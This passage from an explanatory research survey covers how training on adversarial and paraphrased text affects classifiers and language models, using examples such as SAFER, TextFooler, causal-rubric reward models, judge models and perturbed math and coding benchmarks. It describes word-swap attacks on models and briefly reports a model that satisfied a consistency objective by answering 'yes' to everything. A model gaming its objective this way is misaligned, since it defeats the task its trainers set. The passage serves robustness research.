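| Originals and rewrites | 88.5% | 95.1% |

BERT may have learned something about the style of the rewrites, since in another experiment it could tell them from originals 77% of the time. But the mixed training also raised its accuracy by about 4 to 5 points on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, none of which were rewrites.

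### Adversarial texts with outdated labels

An invalid adversarial text and a text from a contrast set can contain the same edit, such as TextFooler's change from "unwise" to "sensible" in a film review. Suppose the original review was negative and the edit made it positive. A developer who adds the edited review to the training data, still labelled "negative", teaches the model that the difference between "unwise" and "sensible" doesn't matter. Kaushik and colleagues would have labelled it "positive", which would teach the model that the difference does matter.

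Training on adversarial texts that fail class equivalency can lead to the reverse error. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggests that attacks change the true label of about a fifth of texts. If so, about a fifth of the adversarial texts added in training teach the model to ignore edits that change the true label.

Wrong labels may explain some of the rise in antonym errors under SAFER. SAFER took its synonyms from an embedding, where words with opposite meanings can be close neighbours, and Chen, Ji and Evans report no human check of the swaps.

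But correct labels may not be enough to prevent the error. Tramèr and colleagues found that even training against pixel changes of less than 0.1 made classifiers more likely to miss edits that change the true label. Changes that small probably altered few true labels, since the program changed the label of only 21% of images at a limit of 0.3.

A model trained only on edits that keep the true label can learn to ignore edits that change it. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case. Researchers trained a model only to answer paraphrased questions consistently, and it gave the same answer, such as "yes", to every question. This is perfectly consistent, so they had to add a training term that rewards correct answers.

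### Large language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the SAFER experiment on a large language model, which would mean training the model to ignore harmless edits and measuring both errors before and after the training.

The method most similar to balanced training was developed for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve or worsen an answer in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also created pairs that deserve equal scores by attaching two answers to an unrelated question that neither answers. The label "tie" is then fairly safe, and nobody has to judge whether an edit was harmless. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, rose by up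 to 5.4%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these errors without training a model. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, they tested seven language models that judge whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right verdict. The models gave graded scores, and the researchers chose cut-offs that kept the verdict the same on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the verdict then stayed the same on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Allowing more errors on harmless edits could have raised the second figure. The models detected edits that extended a claim to more cases more often than edits that only made it sound more certain.

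Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, changed words such as "max" to "min" in 50 programming problems and gave them to six models. They took a program's failure on the original problem's tests as a sign that the model had responded to the change, and only 54% of programs failed. This measure is crude, because a program can also fail through an ordinary mistake. The edits also left the name of the required function unchanged, so the name may have contradicted the new wording in some problems. When a neutral name replaced it, the share of programs that failed rose to 66%.

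Mathematics problems avoid some of this difficulty because a changed problem has its own definite answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) paired simple problems with versions that had one condition changed, and accuracy on the changed versions was often more than 60% lower. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 harder problems and traced many errors to models using a memorized method that no longer applied. Both papers tested models from early 2025 or before, and current models are far better at mathematics, so the size of these losses is out of date.
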